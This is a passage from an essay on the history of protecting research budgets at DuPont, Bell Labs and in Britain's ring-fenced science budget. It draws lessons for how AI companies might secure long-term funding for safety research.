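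The group solved this with a molecular still, a vacuum device in which a cold surface close to the hot mixture traps the water as it escapes. In April 1930 Carothers's associate Julian Hill used one to make a polyester with a molecular weight of more than 12,000, touched the molten mass with a rod and drew out a long fibre. Stretching the cooled fibre to several times its length lined up its molecules and made it much stronger. This was good evidence for Staudinger's view, because ordinary bonds alone had produced a material that behaved like a natural polymer. But the polyester fibres were useless for clothing because they all melted in boiling water.

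Neoprene came out of the same group at almost the same time, but the search that led to it began in a product department. Elmer Bolton, the research director for dyes, had started looking for a synthetic rubber in 1925. From 1926 his chemists worked with Julius Nieuwland, a priest at Notre Dame who had found a way to join acetylene molecules together, but they made little progress towards a rubber in three years. Bolton then moved to the Chemical Department and asked Carothers's group to study the acetylene products. In March 1930 Arnold Collins, who was purifying one of them, isolated a small amount of an unknown liquid and set it aside. A few days later it had turned into a solid that bounced.

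The dye department's researchers had a pilot plant running within 19 months. Joyce gives much of the credit for neoprene to Bolton's six years of persistence, while Mueller gives it to Carothers. The neoprene case is weak evidence for leaving scientists alone, because Collins was working on a problem that Bolton had chosen.

### Bolton and the Depression

By 1930 Stine had moved up to the Executive Committee and Bolton was director of the Chemical Department. Stine had emphasised pure science, but Bolton thought research should aim at clearly defined applications. Ten years earlier Bolton had written that the industry needed to know which research methods gave results soonest and at the lowest cost. Carothers had come on the condition that he would have complete freedom to choose his group's problems. He kept his laboratory and staff but no longer had that complete freedom. The chemists stayed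 in the programme, but some of their work drifted towards commercial applications.

The product departments had a harder time. In 1930 DuPont tied its research spending to sales, so the budget would shrink as the Depression reduced sales. Hounshell reports that the Executive Committee soon suspected the departments' general managers of cutting research too much so that their accounts would look good. The committee judged these managers on profit and loss, so they had the incentive that Stein's model describes. In 1934 it dropped the sales rule and began to fund research projects on their merits, although it still expected a 15 percent return from a new factory. Stine and another executive, Walter Carpenter, also rejected every formula that colleagues had proposed for measuring the return on basic research. Unlike OpenAI's alignment team, the fundamental research programme kept its senior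 advocate, Stine, who now sat on the committee that could have cancelled it.

### Who saved nylon

The fibre research stopped in late 1932. Besides the polyesters, Carothers's group had made a polyamide, a chain with nitrogen in its links, but its melting point was too high for the spinning methods of the time. The chemists had given up on a good material, which manufacturers now sell as nylon 6. According to Mueller, Carothers himself ended the work because the prospects looked so dark, so a guarantee against interference from managers would not have prevented it from ending.

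In early 1934 Bolton urged Carothers to look at the problem again. Carothers suspected that the six-carbon units of the earlier polyamide had curled up into rings instead of joining into chains, so he tried a nine-carbon unit that should not form rings. On 24 May 1934 Donald Coffman drew a fibre from the new polymer. It melted at 195°C and was about as strong and pliable as silk, but the polymer's starting material was very hard to make.

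Within a year the group had narrowed the choice to two other polyamides. Carothers preferred one called 5,10, after the number of carbon atoms in each of its two ingredients. The only practical source of one ingredient was castor oil. Bolton thought a major new fibre should not depend on it and insisted on 6,6, because chemists could make both of its ingredients from benzene, which was plentiful. The group first made 6,6 on 28 February 1935. It melted at 263°C, well above the temperature of an iron, and DuPont chose it that July for full-scale production.

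Nylon therefore needed both the early freedom and the later pressure. Bolton could revive the work in 1934 only because the group had spent two years learning to make long chains. But the same chemists had stopped when the decision was theirs, and the polymer they chose would have made the product dependent on castor oil. Joyce worked under Bolton and plainly admired him, so this account may favour him, but the American Chemical Society and Distillations also credit Bolton with reviving the work.

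Bolton's pressure helped because he and DuPont both wanted a fibre the company could sell. A manager who pushed AI theorists towards a saleable product would probably get a product but lose the theory. It would still be worth copying Bolton's role by giving safety research a persistent director who understands the science well enough to know when a team has given up too soon. That director would have to want safer systems as much as Bolton wanted a fibre.

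### The other groups

Stine chose five lines of study: colloid chemistry, catalysis, the collection of chemical and physical data, organic synthesis and polymerisation. Nylon and neoprene came from the group Stine hired Carothers to lead.

The colloid group did well by scientific standards. According to the Science History Institute's *The Papers of Elmer Otto Kraemer*, Elmer Kraemer led the group from 1927 to 1938 and helped make the study of colloids (mixtures with very fine particles) a quantitative science. In 1933 Kraemer and William Lansing measured the molecular weight of a synthetic polymer with an ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that its large molecules sink. This gave chemists a way to check the size of the molecules Carothers was making. Kraemer also contributed to the development of nylon.

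The programme also included chemical engineering. In 1934, two DuPont engineers, Thomas Chilton and Allan Colburn, published a rule relating heat transfer to mass transfer that students still learn. The catalysis group is harder to assess. The American Chemical Society's history mentions no result from it, but it focuses on Carothers and would probably have left out a modest success.

If one group in five produced nearly all the commercial value, a company that funded only one would probably have missed it. DuPont also depended heavily on one hire, Carothers, who had nearly stayed at Harvard.

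### Judging a programme by nylon

Nylon cost DuPont about $1.96 million to develop, far less than the common estimate of $27 million, which the American Chemical Society repeats. Mueller found the lower figure in a report that had become evidence in an antitrust case, written by a visitor from Imperial Chemical Industries, DuPont's British partner. DuPont had spent $787,000 on research before the pilot plant, $391,000 on the pilot plant and about $782,000 on developing the market. It estimated its 1948 earnings from nylon at $37.9 million before tax.

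Ten years of Stine's original grant would have cost $3 million. If nylon had been worth only its 1948 earnings, about a one-in-twelve chance of discovering it would have covered that cost in expectation. This calculation overstates the return on the research because the earnings came two decades later and also depended on $83.9 million invested in the business, but it also understates the return because nylon sold for many more years.

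So the odds of success did not have to be good, but nobody knows what they were. If twenty companies had each started such a programme with a one-in-twenty chance of discovering something as successful as nylon, on average one would have succeeded, and business schools would have studied that company and forgotten the others. The American Chemical Society notes that only a handful of companies had programmes like DuPont's, so there cannot have been many forgotten failures, but a handful is also too few for a useful estimate of the odds. In a comment on Mueller's paper, the economist Zvi Griliches wrote more generally that economists knew nothing about the overall return on inventive work once unsuccessful efforts were counted.

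The same bias affects which histories get written. Hounshell and Smith wrote the standard account of DuPont's research, *Science and Corporate Strategy*, from company records and interviews. The Hagley Museum and Library's *David A. Hounshell and John K. Smith research notes* records that the idea came from DuPont's chairman, that DuPont paid for the project, and that the historians had free access to its files under the supervision of a committee of its officers. Hounshell's later criticism of the company suggests that this arrangement did not make him timid. The larger problem is that a company whose fundamental research had produced nothing would have had little reason to pay for such a book.

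Mueller's study avoids some of this bias by starting from DuPont's products instead of its laboratories. It covers 25 of the company's most important new products and improvements between 1920 and 1950. DuPont's own people invented ten of them, and the company acquired most of the others, including rayon and cellophane, from outside. Of the 18 entirely new products, DuPont invented only five and shared in the discovery of another.

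This undermines the idea that DuPont grew mainly by inventing things, but it reflects well on Stine's programme. Four of the ten home-grown innovations (neoprene, nylon, the acrylic fibre Orlon and a colour film for motion pictures) came from Carothers's group or built on its work. That is a large return from a programme that began with about 6 percent of the research budget, though turning the discoveries into products took a lot of additional money.

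DuPont missed some of what the programme made possible. Carothers had left polyesters for polyamides, but British chemists returned to polyesters around 1940 and found a usable fibre. DuPont had to buy the rights to it, and sold it as Dacron. A chemical company would count this as a missed opportunity, but in safety research it would be a success if another laboratory completed the work.

After World War II, DuPont's managers drew too simple a lesson from nylon and greatly expanded fundamental research. By Hounshell's account, they forgot how much nylon and neoprene had owed to the company's skill in engineering, manufacturing and marketing. By 1950 DuPont was spending $38 million a year on research, more than seven times as much as when Carothers worked there, but nylon was still its greatest success. Returns diminished for about 15 years, and in the 1960s the company tried to recover with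 a programme of new ventures, which lost so much money that DuPont had to borrow for the first time.

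## Bell Labs and the retreat of companies from basic research

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, had a more dependable income than DuPont's research programme, which executives could have ended at any meeting. From 1925 until the monopoly ended in 1984, telephone subscribers paid for the laboratory's science through their bills. Its researchers invented the transistor and won several Nobel Prizes, but by 2008 it had almost stopped doing basic physics.

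### A charge on the telephone bill

AT&T owned most of the local telephone companies. Each paid AT&T a percentage of its revenue under a contract that dated from the licensing of Alexander Graham Bell's patents. The fee fell from 4.5 to 4 percent in 1918 and to 2 percent at the end of 1927, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. The second cut came when AT&T sold the local companies the telephones it had been renting to them. The fee was 1 percent by 1964, according to Iardella's *Western Electric and the Bell System* (1964).

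In return, AT&T gave the local companies engineering, legal and financial advice and paid for research at Bell Labs. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, paid separately for development, which meant turning new knowledge into equipment that its factories could make. AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of Bell Labs, which worked for both at cost.

Subscribers covered the fee because of how regulators set prices. State commissions controlled local telephone rates, and a company had to show that it needed the revenue to meet its costs, which included the fee. Suppose a local company has costs of $80 million, including the $1 million fee, and regulators allow it a profit of $20 million, so it collects $100 million from subscribers. If AT&T closes the laboratory and drops the fee, the company's costs fall to $79 million. At the next review, regulators lower its rates until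 it collects $99 million, and its profit is $20 million again. The company keeps the saving only until that review, so its owners gain little from cutting research.

Regulators had reason to distrust the fee, because AT&T owned the companies that paid it and could have used it to hide profits. State commissions struggled to get information about such payments, and in the 1930s Congress directed the new Federal Communications Commission to collect it. According to History of Computer Communications, the commission's 1938 draft report recommended direct regulation of Western Electric's prices and competitive bidding for equipment. According to Iardella, regulators still controlled those prices only indirectly in 1964.

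The fee protected research better than a yearly decision by managers would have, though it was not strictly a ring-fence. It also paid for lawyers and accountants, and AT&T's executives decided how to divide it. The contract required local companies to pay the fee, so their heads could not withhold it to raise profits. A Western Electric factory that urgently needed a new switch could pay for more engineers, but it had no claim on the physicists' salaries. The fee rose with telephone revenue, which protected it from eroding as a fixed sum would. DuPont tied its research funding to sales too, in 1930, but its customers could buy less or buy elsewhere, while a household that wanted a telephone usually had only one company to choose from.

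John Rowell, a former Bell Labs physicist, called this income "a tax on telephone bills" in Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991). He thought it helped that the money was predictable and that AT&T stood between the scientists and the people who paid.

### Five hundred researchers among eleven thousand employees

Most of Bell Labs' staff did engineering. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, put the staff at about 11,000, of whom a third were professional scientists and engineers. About 85 percent of these developed equipment for the telephone system or the military. The other 15 percent, about 500 people, were the research staff, less than 5 percent of all employees. Iardella gives a similar figure for research, 12 percent of the technical staff. In 1991 about 1,200 scientists worked in research, which took about 10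 percent of the laboratory's budget. Not all of this research was basic, so basic research was always a small part of a very large organisation.

Nelson found that managers rarely told researchers what to study. They steered the laboratory by choosing whom to hire, so it had no geneticists and few organic chemists. A physicist who became interested in something new could usually pursue it for a while, but if it came to nothing, the managers eventually asked the physicist to return to more relevant work or leave. The laboratory's secure income did not guarantee funding for any individual line of research. Even Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves coming from the Milky Way, had to change subject.

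This freedom also helped Bell recruit. Its salaries were not especially high for industry, but Nelson reported that many scientists who would not work in any other company's laboratory were willing to work there. To bring Carothers to DuPont, Stine had needed to offer nearly double his Harvard salary and do a good deal of persuading.

### The transistor and the soliton

In the summer of 1945 the physicist William Shockley persuaded Bell Labs to bring its solid-state researchers into one group. He thought semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals, were ready for a breakthrough. A quantum theory of them had existed since 1931, and wartime work on radar had taught metallurgists to make very pure crystals. The group started in 1946 with about half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, and probably fewer than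 half of them worked on semiconductors. Nelson estimated that about thirteen people, some of them outside the group, played a major part in the work that followed. The project's stated purpose in early reports was to gain knowledge of semiconductors, with devices mentioned only as examples of what might result.

Shockley nevertheless wanted to build an amplifier, and first tried to control the current in a crystal with an external electric field. In 1946 and 1947 the experiments produced about a thousandth of the effect he had calculated, sometimes in the wrong direction. A manager with a deadline would have had good reason to stop. But John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, suggested that the field was acting on electrons stuck at the crystal's surface, where they could not carry current, and the group designed new experiments to test this.

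On 16 December 1947, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* (1997), Bardeen and Walter Brattain attached metal contacts to a sliver of germanium and amplified a signal nearly a hundredfold. They had wanted an amplifier, but this one did not work the way they had planned. Current in a semiconductor can be carried by negative electrons or by positive "holes", places where an electron is missing. Each crystal has many of one kind of carrier and few of the other, and physicists had concentrated on the more numerous kind, but the new device worked because of the rarer one.

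Once Shockley understood this, he used theory to design a better transistor, with a thin layer of one type of crystal between two layers of the other. Bell Labs had a reliable version by 1951. It then spent more on making transistors cheap and dependable than it had spent on the research.

The transistor group ran its decisive experiment less than two years after it started, but the work on solitons took much longer. A soliton is a pulse of light that keeps its shape in a glass fibre because one distorting effect cancels another. Akira Hasegawa, a Bell physicist, proposed in about 1970 that such pulses could carry signals, but no suitable fibre existed until about 1980. Linn Mollenauer's group then observed solitons in fibre, and in 1988 sent them first 4,000 and then 6,000 kilometres. By then British researchers had invented an amplifier that made the idea practical for undersea cables,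 and AT&T's engineers became very interested.

William Brinkman, the head of the physics division, thought in 1991 that AT&T would probably use solitons. After twenty years, their use was still only a forecast, so the project is better evidence of the laboratory's patience than of the commercial return on it. Mollenauer's group had also kept working through the break-up of AT&T, which funded it.

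### From the break-up to 2008

The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1974. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, AT&T gave up 22 local companies with about $115 billion in assets, which American Heritage puts at three quarters of the Bell System's total. AT&T kept Bell Labs but lost the companies that had paid the fee.

Research at Bell Labs kept its 10 percent share of the laboratory's budget and had as many scientists in 1991 as in 1984. The total budget rose from $1.6 billion in 1981 to about $2.9 billion in 1991, an increase of roughly a fifth after adjusting for consumer prices, even though thousands of employees had moved to other parts of the old Bell System.

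In July 1990 Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Labs, told the staff that university-style research was over. The laboratory planned to shift the balance between physical science and software from 60:40 to 40:60 over about five years, and expected physics to lose 15 to 20 percent of its money and staff. More than 90 percent of the research budget still came from AT&T's general funds, but a chip designer at the laboratory told Physics Today that managers were now urging even scientists supported by those funds to find additional money. A young physicist feared drift, "a kind of gradualism that will be hard to detect", in which the company's needs would come to decide what people studied.

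Brinkman said one purpose of the reorganisation was to secure the future of the most basic physics. The department that did this research grew by half, to about 120 researchers, including one who photographed distant galaxies. But it now depended on its managers' goodwill and the company's profits.

In 1996 AT&T put most of Bell Labs into Lucent Technologies, a new company that sold telecommunications equipment. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs* described a remarkable recovery shortly before 2000, with scores of scientists still doing basic research. Bell Labs then shrank along with Lucent. Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks* reported about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999. About 60 of them did basic research in the physical sciences, down from about 110 a few years earlier. The physical sciences team had 300 to 400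 people in the late 1970s.

Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in late 2006. Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* then put the number of physical scientists at about 100. The increase from the earlier 60 probably reflects a broader count rather than a recovery. Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008) cites an August 2008 report in Nature that four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department. The company had also closed its materials science group and its silicon foundry that year. Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years at the laboratory, recalled in Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008) that the criterion for the first 30 had been "Do good physics".

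Physics research at Bell Labs took 24 years after the break-up to shrink to four physicists, so losing the fee did not cut the research directly, but it removed an income that might have sustained the research through Lucent's troubles. Physics might have declined anyway. The laboratory had about 30 computing researchers around 1970 and about 150 by 1991, so the move towards software started while subscribers were still paying the fee. If AT&T had kept its monopoly, Bell Labs might have had as many scientists in 2008 as before the break-up, but far fewer physicists.

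### The decline across American companies

Many companies that had never had a captive customer also retreated from science. The best statistical evidence comes from *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi. They studied 4,608 publicly traded American companies with research spending and at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. They measured research by counting articles in scientific journals with at least one author from the company, and found 452,297.

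The average number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60 percent over the period. Much of this fall occurred because new companies that published little joined the sample, so the economists also compared each company with its own past. Companies that had already published in the early 1980s reduced their output by about 25 percent per decade, from an average of 19 articles a year to 14. Output fell most in the most influential journals and hardly changed in the least influential quarter. Meanwhile, companies patented more. IBM's articles fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 a year to 3,626.

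Arora and colleagues argue that growing secrecy does not explain why companies published less. They reason that a secretive company would hold back applied results first, since those help competitors most, whereas company articles fell furthest in the leading journals, which tend to publish more basic research. Government surveys also show that basic and applied research fell from 28 percent of corporate research and development spending in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009, with the rest going to development.

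The study also estimated how much investors valued the research, by relating each company's market value to its stock of articles, patents and other assets. For companies with established research, each article was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the 1980s and $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. The value of patents held steady. These are correlations, and a company's articles may partly reflect other qualities that investors liked.

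If companies had cut research because it had become more expensive, their existing scientific expertise should have gained value, as existing houses do when building costs rise. It lost value instead, as houses do when people stop wanting to live in a town. The economists therefore concluded that research had probably become less useful to the companies that paid for it.

They suggest several reasons without testing them against one another. Companies could more easily buy inventions from universities and start-ups. Competition increased, and investors may have become more impatient. Companies also concentrated on fewer products, so an unexpected discovery was less likely to be useful to the company that made it. Nelson had similarly argued that basic research made sense only for companies with a wide range of technology, such as AT&T. An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden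 Goose* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), associated the decline with globalisation and the narrower scope of companies.

Science remained as useful to invention as before. Patents continued to cite scientific articles, and the average age of those articles stayed at about ten years. Companies still needed science but had less to gain from producing it themselves. If so, the managers who cut research were serving their shareholders well, and more patient or better-informed managers might have made the same cuts. That strengthens the case for supporting slow safety research with a rule that protects its budget, or with outside money, rather than relying on a company's own long-term interest.

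### Universities and start-ups

Other organisations took over part of the work. The share of non-federally funded research and development done by companies with more than 10,000 employees fell from 73 percent in 1985 to 51 percent in 2008. Arora and colleagues also cite a later survey of more than 6,000 American companies. Of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009, 49 percent said their most important new product had originated outside the company. Universities, start-ups and other specialists supplied only 17 percent of the inventions in the survey, but these were the most valuable.

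The survey is good evidence that companies found new products elsewhere, but it did not measure how much basic research anyone was doing. The replacement may have been incomplete, because start-ups may lack the resources for large projects and face even stronger pressure for quick results. They also cannot expect a buyer to pay for their science alone. Early in the study's sample of 26,884 acquisitions, buyers paid more for companies with more scientific articles, but this premium had almost disappeared by the later part. Scientists at the acquired companies also published less after the later acquisitions.

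Universities have more time, but they are often far from the engineers who could use their results. Research on American regions suggests that large and small laboratories work best together. Regions with many small laboratories and at least one large one were more innovative than similar regions without that mix, partly because people left the large laboratories to start companies.

Universities could take over AI safety research on the theory of agency, which needs little compute, more easily than research that requires access to the inner workings of the newest models. If an AI company closed a group doing the latter, few outsiders would have the models or the chips to continue its work.

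### Xerox PARC and the risk of isolation

Critics often object that protected laboratories lose touch with the people who should use their work. The standard example is PARC, the copier company Xerox's research centre. Its researchers invented the graphical user interface, the windows and icons most people now use to operate a computer, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. Parts of Bell Labs had a similar reputation. Some of its engineers called the basic researchers "the airlock", and the researchers complained that one development group rejected any idea from outside.

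PARC is a weak example of losing touch with users, since the interface turned out to be what users wanted and Xerox failed to sell it. Arora and colleagues note that companies often fail to profit from discoveries outside their main business, but who profits matters much less in safety research. Isolation can still be a problem, because theorists who never look at current AI systems might spend years on a problem that those systems do not have.

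Bell Labs dealt with this by employing people to connect research with its uses, while leaving the researchers' budget alone. About 17 percent of its technical staff were systems engineers, who knew both the telephone network and the latest research and looked for ways to match them. Nearly a third of the development staff worked at Western Electric's factories. When the transistor was good enough, systems engineers designed equipment around it, development engineers built the equipment, and Western Electric manufactured it. A safety group could copy this by hiring a few people to carry problems and results between its theorists and the teams that train models, without giving those teams control of the theorists' time.

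### How much the monopoly explains

Bell Labs may have been secure simply because AT&T had no competitors, and the financing rules may have been a detail. Orville Butler, a historian of Western Electric, accepts in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (2010) that AT&T could justify basic research as a monopoly but not after the break-up. Daniel Chemla, a physicist who had left Bell Labs, made much the same point in 1991, when he said that a company in a fast, competitive market has to use all its resources.

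A monopoly does not guarantee research, however. Western Union dominated the American telegraph in the 1870s and 1880s but relied mostly on other people's inventions. AT&T's monopoly supplied dependable money, and regulation and politics gave the company reasons to spend some of it on research. Regulators let AT&T recover the cost, and famous discoveries were good publicity for a company that the government might break up. Bell Labs also gave other companies access to the transistor, partly to avoid antitrust action.

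Subscribers had no choice about the charge that funded this work, and Butler found that AT&T often delayed introducing its own inventions to them. As a monopoly, it could bring in a disruptive invention gradually to ensure an adequate return. A similar delay could remove most of the benefit of safety research.

An AI company could copy the licence fee without having a monopoly. One percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have been $116 million, enough to fund a great deal of theoretical research. But if one company raised its prices to cover the fee, some of its customers would go to competitors, and if it paid out of profits, its managers would have a reason to cancel the fee in a bad year. Charging every AI company would mostly solve the first problem, as long as customers could not switch to developers the charge didn't cover. Someone outside the companies would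 also have to collect the money and check how the companies spent it.

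## Britain's ring-fenced science budget

British governments have often promised to ring-fence their science spending, because the money usually belongs to a department with other bills to pay. In the mid-2000s that was the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), which also had to deal with the nuclear industry and failing manufacturers. The ring-fence was supposed to stop the DTI from spending the science budget on these. The record of whether governments kept their promise is unusually good, because the government publishes the figures and members of Parliament question ministers. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has kept a promise to its researchers.

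An office inside the Department of Trade and Industry divided up the science budget. The budget for 2006–07 was £3.2 billion, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Sixth Report* (April 2007). Eight research councils received £2.6 billion of it. Each council funded research in a group of subjects, such as medicine or the environment.

### A loan and then a raid

In February 2006 the DTI borrowed £115 million from the science budget to cover costs elsewhere in the department. In its note on the loan, the science office said that the research councils did not need the money yet and would have it back by the time they did. The DTI was to repay the loan between 2006 and 2008. In February 2007 it took another £68 million from the councils, this time without offering to pay it back.

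The £68 million, about 2 percent of the science budget, came from "end-of-year flexibility", money that the councils had not spent by the end of one year and could carry into the next. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council lost £29 million, or 43 percent of the total, although it received 24 percent of the councils' money. The government defended the decision by saying that it had used accumulated underspends. That may explain the uneven split, since a council with larger underspends had more to lose.

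The defence that the money was spare is weak, however, because the engineering council was considering which programmes and grants to delay or cut, as Guinnessy (2007) reported in *UK bites science*. The DTI had overspent because of the collapse of the carmaker Rover and a restructuring of the nuclear industry. Peter Cotgreave, then director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research, complained that the government was punishing people who had managed their budgets well and rewarding people who had not.

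Taking unspent money does particular harm to slow research, because long projects spend unevenly. Suppose a council saves for four years to buy a large instrument, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the department takes the savings. The savings have only a 66 percent chance (0.9^4) of lasting until the purchase. Money spent on short grants within the year faces no such risk, so a council that fears losing its savings has a reason to stop saving. Managers at an AI company could use the DTI's defence too. If safety researchers leave their chips idle for a month while they design an experiment, a product team could argue that the researchers do not need them.

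The Science and Technology Committee deplored the department's willingness to "raid" the science budget and asked for an absolute commitment to the ring-fence in future. It attributed the problem to the science office's position inside a department with other priorities. Although the committee could embarrass ministers, it had no power to make them return the money.

A month after the raid, the government announced that the science budget would grow by an average of 2.7 percent a year for three years, an increase far larger than the sum it had taken. Martin Rees, the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called the cut "a smallish blip" but said that it made future promises of ring-fencing less credible. If Manso is right that credible promises matter, a small raid can do more harm than the loss of the money itself.

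In December, the Royal Society (2007) told Parliament that the raid had demoralised scientists. It also objected to a reported plan to take a larger sum, £92 million, from a fund that the Medical Research Council had built up from its commercial income. The Society called this a breach of faith with the scientists whose work had earned the money.

### Frozen at £4.6 billion

In October 2010, as a new government was cutting public spending, the chancellor, George Osborne, froze the science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years. The BBC's *Q&A* on the decision reported that some scientists had expected cuts of up to 25 percent, so many were relieved.

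A frozen budget loses purchasing power as prices rise. If prices rise by 10.9 percent over four years, a pound at the end buys what about 90.2 pence (1/1.109 pounds) bought at the start. That is a loss of 9.8 percent, which matches the Treasury's estimate of just under 10 percent. In *Spending Review 2010* (2011), CaSE used later inflation forecasts and estimated a loss of 14.4 percent. It added that research costs might rise faster than other prices, as they had in American biomedicine.

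Inflation turned out lower than CaSE feared. Consumer prices rose by 4.5 percent in 2011, 2.8 percent in 2012, 2.6 percent in 2013 and 1.5 percent in 2014. The GDP deflator, a broader index that the Treasury normally uses for such comparisons, rose much less.

| Measure of prices | Total rise over four years | Loss of purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2010 | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Forecast implied by CaSE's estimate in 2011 | 16.8% | 14.4% |
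| Consumer prices, actual | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| GDP deflator, actual | about 7% | about 6.5% |

Osborne also told the science system to find £324 million of efficiency savings by 2014–15, which it could keep and spend on research. A loss of 9.8 percent on £4.6 billion is about £450 million, so the savings would have covered nearly three quarters of that if they were genuine. Nobody had explained where all the savings would come from. A guarantee set as a share of a growing total, like the levy that funds discretionary research at American national laboratories, would not have eroded in this way, but in 2010 the total was shrinking.

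Departments without special protection did much worse. Outside health and overseas aid, Osborne cut departmental budgets by an average of 19 percent in real terms. Some of those departments also funded research. The environment department planned to cut £43 million from its £210 million research budget, a fall of 20 percent before inflation, according to CaSE's *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering* (2011).

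Much of this advantage came from Osborne's choice of a high figure, which scientists had lobbied hard for. The ring-fence then stopped the department that held the money from moving it during the next four years, but it could not have stopped a chancellor from setting the budget at £3.5 billion.

### Moving the fence

The £4.6 billion science budget that Osborne froze covered different spending from the one the DTI had taken money from. The earlier budget consisted mainly of the research councils' running costs and their capital spending, which pays for buildings and large equipment. Osborne's budget excluded all capital spending and added about £1.6 billion a year that universities receive according to the quality of their past research. It also included all the spending of the new UK Space Agency.

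CaSE calculated what happened under each definition. The figures in the table are in millions of pounds, without adjustment for inflation.

| What the budget includes | 2010–11, previous government's plan | 2010–11, new government's figure | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 4,124 | 3,924 | 3,628 |
| New definition | 4,588 | 4,575 | 4,576 |
| Everything in either definition | 5,790 | 5,725 | 5,399 |

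CaSE concluded that the old science budget would fall by 12 percent. It measured from the previous government's plan, so its figure includes £200 million that was cut in 2010–11, before the four-year freeze began. Measured from the new government's own starting point, the fall is 7.5 percent, so Osborne still could not have claimed a freeze under the old definition. Combined spending on everything covered by either definition fell by 5.7 percent in cash, or about 15 percent after adjusting for the inflation that was forecast in 2010. That is not much better than the average loss of 19 percent in other departments.

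This is a clear case of relabelling, and it affected funding as well as presentation. Capital spending on research, no longer protected by the ring-fence, was due to fall by nearly 46 percent over the four years. This was slightly more than the 43 percent cut to the whole capital budget of the business department, which by then held the science budget. Much of this "capital" was also less optional than the word suggests, since it included the staff and parts needed to maintain existing machines. CaSE pointed out that two national facilities, including one for laser research, were already running below capacity for lack of money, although an extra day's operation cost little compared with the facility itself.

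The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which pays for large instruments and for Britain's part in projects such as the Large Hadron Collider, was badly exposed to capital cuts. Jump (2010), in *Research intelligence*, reported that 17 percent of the council's spending came from the unprotected capital budget. Such cuts could leave particle physicists with secure grants but without the working machines they needed for their research.

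The new definition did help slow work in one way, by bringing universities' quality-related funding inside the fence. This protected some of the most flexible support British researchers had. Universities may spend the money as they like, so a physics department can use it to support a project that no council has yet agreed to fund.

### New commitments after 2015

In November 2015 Osborne promised to protect the budget, by then £4.7 billion, against inflation as well. Social Science Space's *Spending Review* (2015) collected the reactions. James Wilsdon, a science policy researcher, noted that with inflation close to zero, the promise meant little more than another cash freeze. Jenny Rohn, who chaired the campaign group Science is Vital, warned that the ring fence might be "more porous" and that additions would dilute the budget.

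The largest addition was the Global Challenges Research Fund, worth £1.5 billion over five years, for research on the problems of developing countries. The government counted it both as part of the protected science budget and as overseas aid. According to the research councils, the science budget excluding capital would be more than £500 million a year higher by the end of the decade. If it rose by £500 million in five equal steps, the extra money over five years would total £1.5 billion, the same as the new fund, leaving no increase for existing research, even to cover inflation.

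The new fund supported real research, some of which may have been slow. But a ministry could keep its promise to protect science spending in real terms while moving the money to something else it had promised to fund. An AI company could do the same by using its existing safety budget to pay for safety tests that a new law requires.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Science later got its own department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In October 2025 it set out plans to spend £58.5 billion on research and development over the four years from April 2026, including £38.6 billion for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that now contains the research councils (DSIT, 2025). The department listed "protecting curiosity-driven, foundational science" among its priorities. But it described its figures as a guide and said it would manage its money in a "more agile"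 way, moving funds between years and taking them from programmes that were not delivering.

This flexibility makes a delayed project less likely to lose its money at the end of the year, which was one of the problems in 2007. It also makes a raid on the budget harder to recognise. Everyone could see that the DTI had broken a rule when it took £68 million, but if the published figures are only a guide, a minister can depart from them without breaking a rule.

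In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the new department and split its work among other departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). UKRI now answers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, an arrangement similar to the one that the earlier committee had blamed for the 2007 raid. Paul Nurse, the president of the Royal Society, responded in the Society's *Changes to government science department* that science must be "in no way a junior partner".

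The merged department soon had to help pay for defence. In June the government had asked every department to give up 1 percent of its capital budget for this purpose, while protecting day-to-day spending on frontline services, according to the UK government's *defence investment plan oral statement*. The cut reached research because the national accounts now treat research and development as capital. According to Coe (2026) in *The Budget*, the chancellor took a further 1 percent in October, for the three years from 2027–28, and the department will probably have about £1 billion less over four years. The secretary of state had already said that part of the defence money had to come from the former science department's budget.

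Ministers have not decided where the cuts will fall. If they cut UKRI's budget by the same percentages, it will lose about £680 million over the four years, or nearly 2 percent. That is ten times what the DTI took in 2007, which was also about 2 percent, but for a single year.

Another £1 billion will stay inside UKRI but be spent on a different purpose. Burnham promised it to "world-leading clusters", groups of innovative companies and researchers in particular places. The science minister told a parliamentary committee that the money would come from changing UKRI's priorities, and "clearly" not from discovery research (Salmon, 2026, *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*). UKRI's budgets for government priorities and for innovative companies total £15.7 billion over the four years, so they could supply the money without cuts to discovery research. But the minister's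 assurance is much weaker protection than the rule that the DTI broke.

### Slow work inside a protected total

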